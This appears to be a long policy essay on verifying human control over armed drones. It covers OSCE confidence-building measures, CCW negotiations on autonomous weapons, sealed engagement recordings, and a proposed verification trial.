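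Nadibaidze's comparison of France, Russia and the United Kingdom shows why a definition of human control matters. All three said that people must keep control of weapons. But the United Kingdom reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", which hardly any weapon can do. France wanted to rule out only fully autonomous weapons, and Russia opposed a treaty banning them. Under at least some of these positions, a drone that picks a lorry and fires while an operator watches could pass as human-controlled.

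A declaration would disclose nothing about any weapon, but it would give other states a standard for judging an owner's statements, which is missing from the exchange that Egel proposes. However, the need for consensus tends to make the wording vague. The CCW's 2019 guiding principles, also adopted by consensus, state that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons but, as Nadibaidze points out, do not explain what control means.

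### Leaving the software alone

Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that states will not amend the document soon and recommends that they voluntarily copy some of its provisions and apply them to military AI. Miotto works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre but writes in a personal capacity.

In their reports on defence planning (Chapter II), states could add what they spend on military AI, which weapons contain it and how it changes their doctrine. Senior officers could then discuss this information at the existing seminars. Under the risk reduction chapter (Chapter III), states could use their contact points to explain accidents involving AI, and keep a shared record of where each accident happened, which weapon was involved and what went wrong. The chapter on contacts (Chapter IV) already requires demonstrations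 of new weapons, and hosts could use them to show what AI adds.

Miotto leaves out measures that would reveal how the software works. A state is unlikely to publish a "system card", a document that sets out what an AI model is for and where it fails, because an adversary would read it as a list of weaknesses. Experts also doubt that anyone can reliably test whether such software behaves as intended. Miotto therefore focuses on the hardware and the intentions behind it, arguing that a government may care more about why a neighbour has sent a self-navigating surveillance drone to the border than about how well the drone's software works.

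That is plausible for an unarmed drone. If the drone carries missiles, the government will also want to know whether it can fire them without an order, and the hardware cannot show this. Miotto's measures cover military AI in general, and each state can choose whether to mention human control.

### Sealed recordings without a treaty

The more modest of Altmann's two suggestions is that states exchange photographs of their remotely operated weapons, as they already do for major weapons, and add the size. This would help a radar operator or an inspector recognise a type of weapon, but it would not show who controls it.

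The more ambitious proposal is to use sealed recordings as a voluntary measure before any treaty exists. A state would record its drone attacks and compute the hashes as in the treaty version, but a trusted intermediary would hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording is authentic. Altmann does not say who the intermediary might be or who could ask.

The treaty version requires every attack to be under human control, and the treaty organisation inspects the glass boxes and decides which records to examine. A voluntary measure has no such rule, and the state decides what to show. If a state made 1,000 drone attacks in a year and software chose the target in 30 of them, the state could release 100 recordings from the other 970, and the intermediary would truthfully confirm every one. If the intermediary instead picked 100 recordings at random from all 1,000, it would have about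 a 96% chance of including at least one of the 30.

Without inspections, the intermediary also can't know that a glass box made the hash. It can confirm only that the file existed when the state deposited the hash and that nobody has altered the file since. This can still help a state answer an accusation, if it deposited the hash soon after the attack.

Each state could combine a day's hashes into one code and send it to all the other governments over the OSCE Communications Network, which links their capitals. States would then not need a single intermediary, and anyone could check a recording released later against the code. But the code would not show how many attacks it covered, so nobody would notice if an attack were left out.

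### What governments have asked for

Governments have shown more interest in drones than in human control over them. An undated OSCE press release cites unmanned aerial vehicles as one reason to modernise the Vienna Document, and calls for a way to investigate the facts after a hazardous military incident. When Germany submitted its package of changes, Niels Annen, a minister of state, said that arms control in Europe was "scarcely keeping pace with reality". The German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany presents proposals to the OSCE on adjusting the Vienna Document* (2019) says the proposals include crisis-response measures.

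Miotto reports that from 2019 to 2021 states discussed military AI in the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly and its Forum for Security Co-operation, including whether to update the Vienna Document to cover it. In 2019 the Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, urged OSCE states to support negotiations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Neither body has continued these discussions recently.

In May 2021 an outside expert, Vestner (2021), suggested in *The OSCE's Potential to Reduce Uncertainty* that states tell the Forum which tasks they give to AI, how they fit it into their command structures and how they ensure human control. Vestner thought it hard to design formal measures before anyone understood AI's effects on security. No government appears to have publicly proposed that the Vienna Document require states to disclose how people control their weapons.

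### The proposals side by side

The ratings of intrusiveness below are rough, since armed forces differ in what they consider secret.

| Measure | Provision it builds on | What the state discloses | What others learn about human control | Intrusiveness | Needs consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register (Egel) | Yearly data on major weapons | Which partly autonomous weapons it has | Which weapons to ask about | Low | Yes |
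| Exchange on control (Egel; similar in Favaro) | Technical data on each type | Tasks of the software and of the operator | How the state says control works | Medium | Yes |
| Exchange of doctrine (Egel) | Defence planning | Limits on targets, places and modes | What commanders are supposed to do | Medium | Yes |
| Visits and demonstrations (Egel) | Visits and observation | Operators taking control | That a means of control exists and works | High | Yes |
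| Declaration (Nadibaidze) | None | Nothing about its weapons | What the state has agreed to call control | Low | Yes |
| Planning data on AI (Miotto) | Chapter II, defence planning | Spending, equipment and doctrine | Little, unless the doctrine covers it | Low | No |
| Incident contacts and shared record (Miotto) | Chapter III, risk reduction | Place, weapon and type of failure | The owner's account of one incident | Low | No |
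| Demonstrations of new weapons (Miotto) | Chapter IV, contacts | What AI adds to the weapon | Nothing, unless the host shows the controls | Medium | No |
| Photographs and size (Altmann) | Photographs and technical data | Appearance and dimensions | Nothing | Low | Only if compulsory |
| Voluntary sealed recordings (Altmann) | None | Hashes, then recordings of its choice | Who commanded the attacks it chooses to show | High for recordings | No |

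The measures that need no consensus mostly say little about human control. Sealed recordings are the exception, but the state chooses the evidence.

### Can a demonstration show what happens in war?

Miotto and Egel both want demonstrations, but they disagree about what visitors should see. Miotto thinks a state might gladly show even its adversaries how AI helps an armoured vehicle navigate, because doing so would advertise its strength, but that observing exercises would be too sensitive. Egel thinks OSCE states are so used to visiting one another's bases that they could reasonably accept foreign officers watching training or seeing an operator override a weapon.

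Miotto is probably right that states will refuse to open their software, but an operator can call off an attack in front of visitors without showing them any code. Most of the secrets visitors could learn would be on the screen, such as how sharp the camera is or how long a command takes to reach the drone. The host could hide the camera's sharpness by using a training video. A government that says its weapons are under human control would also have a motive to invite visitors, since it gains from proving the claim to others. Egel's demonstrations therefore look feasible, at least between states that still admit each other's officers.

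Demonstrations for visitors would provide only limited evidence of human control, because the host chooses the crew, the drone, the target and the weather. Visitors who see one successful override learn only that an override is possible. At 95% confidence, a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. After 20 successes in 20 attempts, the limit falls to about 14%, and it applies only to the conditions on that training ground.

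Visitors could learn more from the visit if they chose some of the test conditions. They might draw the crew and the drone by lot, decide when to cut the radio link, and have a bus drive into the camera's view after the operator has selected a target. If the drone's owner had declared that it would turn back when the link failed, but it continued its attack, the visitors would have found a false declaration that exchanging forms could not expose.

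Even a demanding test of this kind can show only that a person is able to control the weapon, not how a force uses it in war. Enemy jamming may be far stronger than the host's, crews may be exhausted, and a commander may have ordered them to approve every target the software proposes. The force may also use a different mode.

What visitors see could also be compared with later evidence. If they saw the operator select a target and then give a separate command to fire, but a sealed recording from the next war shows both happening with one click, the owner has changed something and can be asked to explain the change.

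Software updates are a problem for this plan. According to Egel, states have to report new types or versions of major weapons, but the duty to hold a demonstration, as Miotto quotes it, applies only to "a new type". An update that removed the need for the operator's approval would hardly count as a new type of aircraft, so it would not require a new demonstration. A measure on human control would need to require one whenever the operator's role changes.

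### The sixteen cyber measures

Egel, Nadibaidze and Miotto all point to the OSCE's voluntary measures against conflict in cyberspace as a precedent. OSCE states agreed on eleven of these measures in December 2013 and added five in March 2016. According to the OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*, they are not binding, but all 57 states have made a political commitment to them.

The full text is in the record of the OSCE's *1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2016). States are to share their national strategies, terminology and views on threats, though each state decides how much to reveal about threats and strategies. They are also to name a contact point, hold consultations when an incident causes tension, and meet at least three times a year. In addition, they agreed to encourage the reporting of security flaws.

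Two years after Russia annexed Crimea, the United States chaired the working group that drafted the new measures, and Russia joined the consensus. The Russian delegation said this was possible "regardless of the political situation" and stressed that the measures were voluntary. Later in the same meeting, Ukraine, the EU and the United States spoke about Russia's aggression.

The OSCE says that 98% of states had implemented at least one of the sixteen measures by 2020, and that it counts a measure as implemented only if a state actively uses it. Implementing one measure out of sixteen is a low standard. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) provides much better evidence because it examines the measures one at a time.

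The contact points are the clearest success. Around 60% of states had named one in 2015, and now all but one have. The OSCE says it checks twice a year that they respond, and that 86 of them from 51 states met in June 2024. States have also used the network for real incidents. Pleil reports that Kazakhstan asked another state for information during a cyber incident, that the Czech Republic warned others about attacks on hospitals during the pandemic, and that Germany has shared information on major incidents since May 2022.

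Consultations have a weaker record. States rehearsed the procedure in 2024 and 2025 but have not yet used it in a real case. Pleil still rates the measure as widely implemented because of these exercises. Pleil gives the measure on cybercrime laws the same rating, while acknowledging that states passed those laws for reasons other than the OSCE. Pleil rates the sharing of views on threats as implemented, but not widely.

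Nadibaidze's proposal could run into the same problem as the OSCE's plan for a common glossary of cyber terms, because "human control" would be at least as hard to define. States agreed to exchange their own definitions first and to work towards the common glossary later. Serbia led the exchange, and the collection now has more than 2,000 terms. The OSCE has given up on the common glossary because the terms involve too many political disagreements.

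None of the sixteen measures involves a state describing its own cyber weapons, letting foreign officers watch an exercise or explaining who authorises an attack. Miotto cites research suggesting that only like-minded states would agree to watch one another's cyber exercises. The measures are therefore a good precedent for Miotto's contact points and exchanges of doctrine, but Egel has to rely on the Vienna Document itself as a precedent for visits.

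### An armed drone strays over a border

This invented case extends Miotto's example of a drone whose navigation fails. A drone with four missiles is patrolling near its own country's border at night. At 03:11 jamming cuts its radio link and its satellite positioning. It turns for home, as programmed, but its software matches the river below to the wrong river on its stored map. At 03:14 it crosses into the neighbouring country at 180 kilometres an hour. At 03:17, when the drone is nine kilometres inside, the link returns and the operator turns it round. It leaves at 03:20 without having fired.

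The neighbour's air-defence commander has six minutes to decide whether to shoot it down.

Photographs, size data and the register help immediately if the air-defence unit already has them. A pilot sent up to look can recognise the type, and the commander learns that the aircraft is armed, which may make shooting more likely.

In the exchange on control, the owner might state that an operator selects every target and that the drone flies home if it loses contact. If the commander then sees it flying the other way, an honest malfunction will look more like a lie the more precise the statement was. A good entry would therefore also include how the drone finds its way home and what happens if it gets lost.

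**Doctrine and planning data** help the commander interpret the flight. The owner's doctrine might require armed drones to stay five kilometres from the border in peacetime, and the owner might have explained the new patrols in its planning report. The commander can then see that the flight breaks the owner's rules, which suggests an accident or a change of policy.

**Last year's demonstration** showed the neighbour's officers how an operator calls off an attack. Between 03:11 and 03:17 no operator could have done so.

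For the two governments, whether the drone's owner kept its commitment depends on how the declaration defines human control. The owner kept it if human control means that a person decides every attack, because the drone did not attack, but broke it for six minutes if a person must always be able to intervene.

**A contact point** is the only measure that could change what happens before 03:20. The owner doesn't know where its drone is, but the neighbour can see it on radar, so a call would help both sides. The owner could say that it had lost contact and the drone had no orders to attack. But the call has to reach a duty officer within a minute or two. In the cyber network's tests, contacts get 24 hours to confirm their details and 48 hours to deal with a complicated incident. That is too slow for drones, so states would need a direct line between their air-defence centres.

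The shared record of incidents becomes more useful over the following months. One crossing looks like bad luck, but five by the same type of drone suggest a fault, or an owner that is testing its neighbour's radar. Governments could raise the matter in the Forum. If they had also created the investigation mechanism that the OSCE press release calls for, investigators could compare the drone's flight log with the neighbour's radar track, which the owner cannot alter.

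**Sealed recordings** would not cover the flight, because Altmann's scheme seals only records of attacks and no attack took place. States could extend the scheme to any armed flight that loses contact or crosses a border. If the owner deposited the hash of the flight log at 03:25, the neighbour could later confirm that nobody had rewritten the log after the protests began.

If the drone had fired a missile at a border post, a recording would exist. The voluntary version would then be faster than the treaty version, because an owner that wanted to prevent a war could release the recording the same morning, while a treaty organisation would wait months before asking for it.

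## Would states accept these measures, and where could they start?

A government accused of an illegal drone attack would welcome a recording that cleared it, but would be much less willing to accept a duty to hand over recordings that incriminate it. Altmann thinks the main problem is a lack of political will, and that technology and money are minor obstacles. That is broadly right, but states have several reasons to refuse, and some of them can be answered better than others.

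### Reasons to refuse

States raise secrecy early in any negotiation. Shortly before the CCW's expert group adopted a draft text in September 2026, Türkiye said that nothing in it required states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to the United Nations transcript. A sealed recording contains none of these, but it does reveal how a crew works and, even after months of delay, how good the camera is. This gives states reason to limit what inspectors see, but little reason to refuse to seal records at all, since a hash reveals none of the footage.

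Armed forces would worry at least as much about the legal risk to their own people. An engagement record identifies the operator and the commander, so a file that proves a human ordered the attack could also help to prove that the attack was a war crime. A treaty could let states replace names with codes and restrict the treaty organisation to the question of human control. Civil aviation has a comparable rule for cockpit voice recordings, which states should use only to investigate accidents unless a national authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. A drone treaty would need a similar exception, because no international body could watch film of a massacre and confirm only that a human had ordered it. These limits would therefore reduce the legal risk but not remove it. This is probably the hardest practical objection, and Altmann does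 not address it. However, a recording can also protect a crew by showing what was on its screen.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. That is true of a large drone that costs millions. For a small explosive drone, it depends on where the recorder is. If a force used a million 500-dollar drones a year, a 50-dollar recorder on each would add a tenth to the price, or 50 million dollars in total, and all the recorders would be destroyed with the drones. If a 500-dollar recorder at the control station served 500 drones instead, the force would need 2,000 recorders and spend 1 million dollars. It could no longer check the station's recording against one from the drone, but that check is mostly lost with one-way drones anyway, because the onboard recorder is destroyed.

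Inspectors would cost more than recorders. Visiting 2,000 stations twice a year would take about 30 teams, each making three visits a week for 45 weeks, and many of the stations would be within range of enemy artillery. These are good reasons to collect the codes remotely and visit only a sample of stations. If cheap drones were exempt, the measures would miss most of the attacks in a war like Ukraine's.

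States have reason to fear that a rival will cheat, since records reveal little about a drone that nobody registered. Verification is meant to reduce this fear, but Altmann points out that opponents of arms control have sometimes used verification as a pretext. Doubts about verification were a major point when the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The US National Academies then published reports on the technical questions in 2002 and 2012, but the United States still has not ratified the treaty. Better evidence can persuade a government that sincerely doubts it could detect cheating, but not one that objects to the limit itself.

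Some governments dislike the limit. In September 2026 Russia told the committee preparing the CCW's review conference that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions on autonomous weapons and considerable advantages in having them, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to choose the "forms and methods", and said its position had not changed. Altmann hopes such governments will come to see a ban as serving their own "enlightened" interest, because an arms race would leave everyone less secure.

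No recorder can overcome that objection, but a less ambitious rule could avoid it. A state could agree to record all its attacks, including autonomous ones. It would keep the weapon and give up only the option of later denying its use.

### The mandate of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that the 128 member states put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that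 supported or were open to negotiating one.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this result "a significant step forward", while the broadcaster Swissinfo called it a minimal consensus. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the group can now draft an instrument rather than only formulate possible elements of one, but any member can still block a binding text in 2028.

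The UN Secretary-General wanted a binding treaty in 2026. In March, the expert group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that states would realistically miss that deadline (Al-Monitor, 2026). A CCW protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, so even if negotiations succeed, it is unlikely to bind any state before the second half of 2029.

### What the draft text says about records

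The expert group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. The summary by In den Bosch for the preparatory committee lists a definition, the application of humanitarian law, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. It does not mention verification, confidence-building or records of use.

An earlier full draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, has two passages that come close to these measures. It encourages "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices between States" on legal reviews of new weapons, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It also requires "effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents that may have broken humanitarian law. Those mechanisms are internal, so a state need not share its reports with other states. The draft does not oblige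 states to record their attacks or let anyone check them.

Negotiators came closest to this subject when they discussed whether autonomous weapons should be "traceable". The July 2026 draft required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep that requirement. To make the term more specific, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed on 2 September that states "should retain records such as operational logs" that would let them review how the weapons had functioned, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. The United Kingdom objected to "traceable" because engineers usually use it to mean that they can reconstruct how an AI system produced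 its output, not that they can trace a weapon back to an accountable person. The objection is a good one, and it makes the word a weak basis for checking who ordered an attack.

The proposed sentence on logs would have extended the paragraph on internal investigations, but it would still have let each state keep its logs to itself. The next morning In den Bosch announced that he had cut that paragraph to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the United Nations transcript. Traceability was still in the new draft, since another United Nations transcript shows Peru praising it that afternoon. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

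The draft's definition creates a different problem for sealed recordings. In den Bosch said on the record that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its purpose. A drone with both modes would therefore count as autonomous even on a day when an operator selected every target. But the December draft does not prohibit such weapons or require a human order for each attack. It requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", partly through limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.

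A record would have to contain different information to show whether a state had kept to such limits. Suppose a commander switches on a loitering drone for 40 minutes, over an area of three kilometres by two, to attack at most two radar vehicles. The glass box would have to seal those settings when the commander entered them. An attack logged in minute 52 would then show that the drone had exceeded its time limit. Altmann's test requires a human command before every launch, so all of this drone's attacks would fail it, including those the draft would allow.

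The chair also removed a paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some states rejected the word "shall" in that paragraph, and replacing it with "should" might have weakened their existing duties. Without limits on possession, inspectors would have no forbidden stocks to look for, so evidence about use would matter more.

Hardly anyone in Geneva has asked for such evidence. The ICRC's proposed additions would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, but they do not cover verification. None of the group's 2026 side events listed by UNODA (2026) was about verification either. Altmann noted the same gap in 2024. States could begin to fill it during the next two years of drafting with the sentence on logs and a voluntary exchange on how they record attacks.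 The United Kingdom already argues that exchanging practice on legal reviews can build "international confidence", and the same reasoning would apply to recordings.

### The argument over where to talk

The OSCE would be the natural place for that exchange, but its members disagree about whether the subject belongs there. In late January 2025 Spain, which was about to chair the Forum for Security Co-operation, announced a dialogue on the responsible military use of emerging technologies. Graef reports that several states welcomed the plan, while Russia opposed it because the CCW's expert group already discussed such matters. The group's Geneva text contains no confidence-building measures, which weakens that objection. In Geneva, Russia also wants each state to choose its own methods of control. Together, these positions leave no forum in which Russia would have to explain how it controls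 its drones.

Western governments have restricted discussion too. Their policy of "no business as usual", adopted after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and tightened after the 2022 invasion, limits direct contact with Russia and Belarus and keeps the war at the centre of every security discussion. They argue that ordinary talks on confidence-building would make Russia's violations seem normal. That position is defensible, but it means governments miss a chance to learn about Russian drones by asking. Graef notes that states already interpret the policy differently, which leaves some room for limited initiatives.

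Graef suggests discussing new technology as a tool for monitoring and verification, which may be easier to get onto an agenda. Graef also suggests reviving the Structured Dialogue, an informal OSCE forum that all 57 states approved in 2016. Russia and Belarus say it should deal only with future arms control and confidence-building measures. A session on recordings of drone attacks would fit even within those limits.

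Finland chaired the OSCE in 2025 and Switzerland took over for 2026, but neither brought Russia back into the Vienna Document's exchanges. Switzerland was still unusually well placed, because its ambassador also presided over the CCW conference. Neutral states have helped break such a deadlock before. A meeting that opened in Madrid in November 1980 soon stalled, and the invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland deepened the divisions. Neutral states drafted a compromise that governments accepted in 1983, and it led to the Stockholm measures of 1986. The compromise also depended on major powers being willing to bargain, and there is less sign of that willingness now.

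### Four places to begin

| Starting point | Who must agree | What others could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state publishes how it records attacks | That state | The cost, the faults and what its forces are willing to show | Nobody checks what it leaves out |
| A group of willing states | Its members | Whether foreigners can examine records without learning much else | The keenest states use few armed drones |
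| Ceasefire monitoring in Ukraine | Russia and Ukraine, plus all OSCE states if the OSCE runs it | Who ordered a particular attack | It needs a ceasefire first |
| A CCW instrument | All members, by consensus | What the main drone powers will accept | A single state can block it |

A group of willing states would need at least one member with recent experience of drone warfare, and none of the seven states that led the push for a protocol is a major user of armed drones. Ukraine would be the most valuable addition. It has a huge archive of strike footage and, even while at war, told the expert group that the duty to investigate violations "does not lie exclusively within the internal jurisdiction of the state". Ukraine might still refuse to reveal how its newest drones find their targets, so a pilot project would do better to start with older models.

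A ceasefire in Ukraine would make the inspectors' task much simpler, because any attack would be a violation and there might be few enough violations to examine every one. Each side would probably blame its own violations on a malfunction or a disobedient unit. A sealed record could show whether an operator had commanded an attack or a drone left in automatic mode had attacked without a command.

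The OSCE's last monitoring mission in Ukraine, from 2014 to 2022, relied on outside companies to fly its long-range drones and struggled to find people who could analyse the images. Graef wants states to train analysts before a ceasefire, and suggests using Open Skies aircraft with officers from several states on board, so that Russia and Ukraine would have less reason to dispute the images. Those flights could photograph craters and wrecks, but only the two armed forces could supply records of who ordered an attack.

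States that want a treaty could also negotiate one among themselves outside the CCW, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. Opponents could not then veto the text, but Russia calls other forums counterproductive, and a treaty without the main drone powers would yield few records worth examining. Some European members are also leaving the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

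The most promising route is to start with one state, add a small group that includes a state using unmanned systems in war, and take the results to Geneva before drafting there ends in 2028. Only the last step requires an opponent's consent.

### Who should inspect?

Altmann prefers a single international body to states inspecting one another, and the case for one is strong for recordings. If 40 drone-owning states all examined one another's footage, there would be 1,560 pairings of inspector and host, and in many of them the inspector would be an officer from an enemy state. With one organisation there would be 40 pairings, and the same examiners could apply the same standard to every state. Small states without intelligence services would also benefit from its findings.

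A single organisation would also give spies one place to target, and states would have to agree on its budget, its staff and who may order an inspection. States can start sooner by inspecting one another, because many OSCE members already have verification centres with trained officers. But these visits stop when relations break down, which is when other states most need them.

The two models suit different tasks. Officers from other states could visit bases, count drones and check the seals on glass boxes, much as they already inspect conventional weapons. A small international staff could hold the hashes and be the only foreigners to see any footage.

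### Rehearsing before there is a treaty

Nuclear inspectors face a problem similar to the one with drone footage. To verify disarmament, they would have to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it is built. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. They developed information barriers, which measure the radiation from a closed container but display only whether it passes an agreed test.

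The United Kingdom and Norway began working on the problem in 2007. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, so Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host and British experts played the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon, so a mistake could not reveal a real secret. Engineers from both countries built an information barrier together, which gave each side reason to trust it.

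Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States later formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership and held an exercise at a British air base in 2017. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, founded in 2014, brought in more than 25 countries, and Germany and France staged a mock dismantlement in Jülich in 2019. No disarmament treaty has yet used these methods, but governments learned which procedures work before they had to sign an agreement.

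A trial of sealed drone recordings could reverse the states' usual roles. A state without armed drones would act as the owner of armed drones, flying commercial drones with dummy missiles over a training range, and a state that uses armed drones would supply the inspectors. Engineers from both states would build the glass boxes. A government that doubts the idea should supply the team that tries to cheat, since it would look hardest for weaknesses and other sceptics would take its verdict seriously. A neutral institute would keep a record of which simulated attacks involved no cheating.

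The crews would carry out 300 simulated attacks. The cheats would tamper with 145 of them, using each of five tricks 29 times. The inspectors would not know the tricks or the numbers.

| Trick | What should expose it |
|---|---|
| A program sends the attack command while the operator does nothing | The film of the hands does not match the command log |
| The console records yesterday's video | The shadows and movement do not match the weather and flight log |
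| The drone fires first and the command follows | The times in the two glass boxes are in the wrong order |
| Someone moves a glass box to another drone | The seal or registration number is wrong |
| A crew attacks with no glass box running | Observers on the range saw an attack that has no identifier |

The inspectors would examine all the records instead of a sample, because the purpose is to measure how often they recognise each trick. At ten minutes a record, that would take about 45 hours. If they caught all 29 cases of one trick, they could be 95% confident of recognising at least 90% of such cases. If there were only eight cases and they caught them all, they could be equally confident of recognising only at least 69%. They should also raise no alarm over the 155 honest attacks, so that they could be 95% confident that their rate of false accusations is below 2%.

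For the armed forces, success would also mean that the equipment does not noticeably delay an attack command and that honest records still match their hashes after rough handling, jamming and the loss of drones. Before the trial, the owner would write down ten secrets, such as the camera's range and the delay on the radio link. Afterwards, the inspectors would try to work them out from the records. If they got most of them right, the owner would have to show less of each record, and the inspectors would repeat the test to see how many tricks they could still catch.
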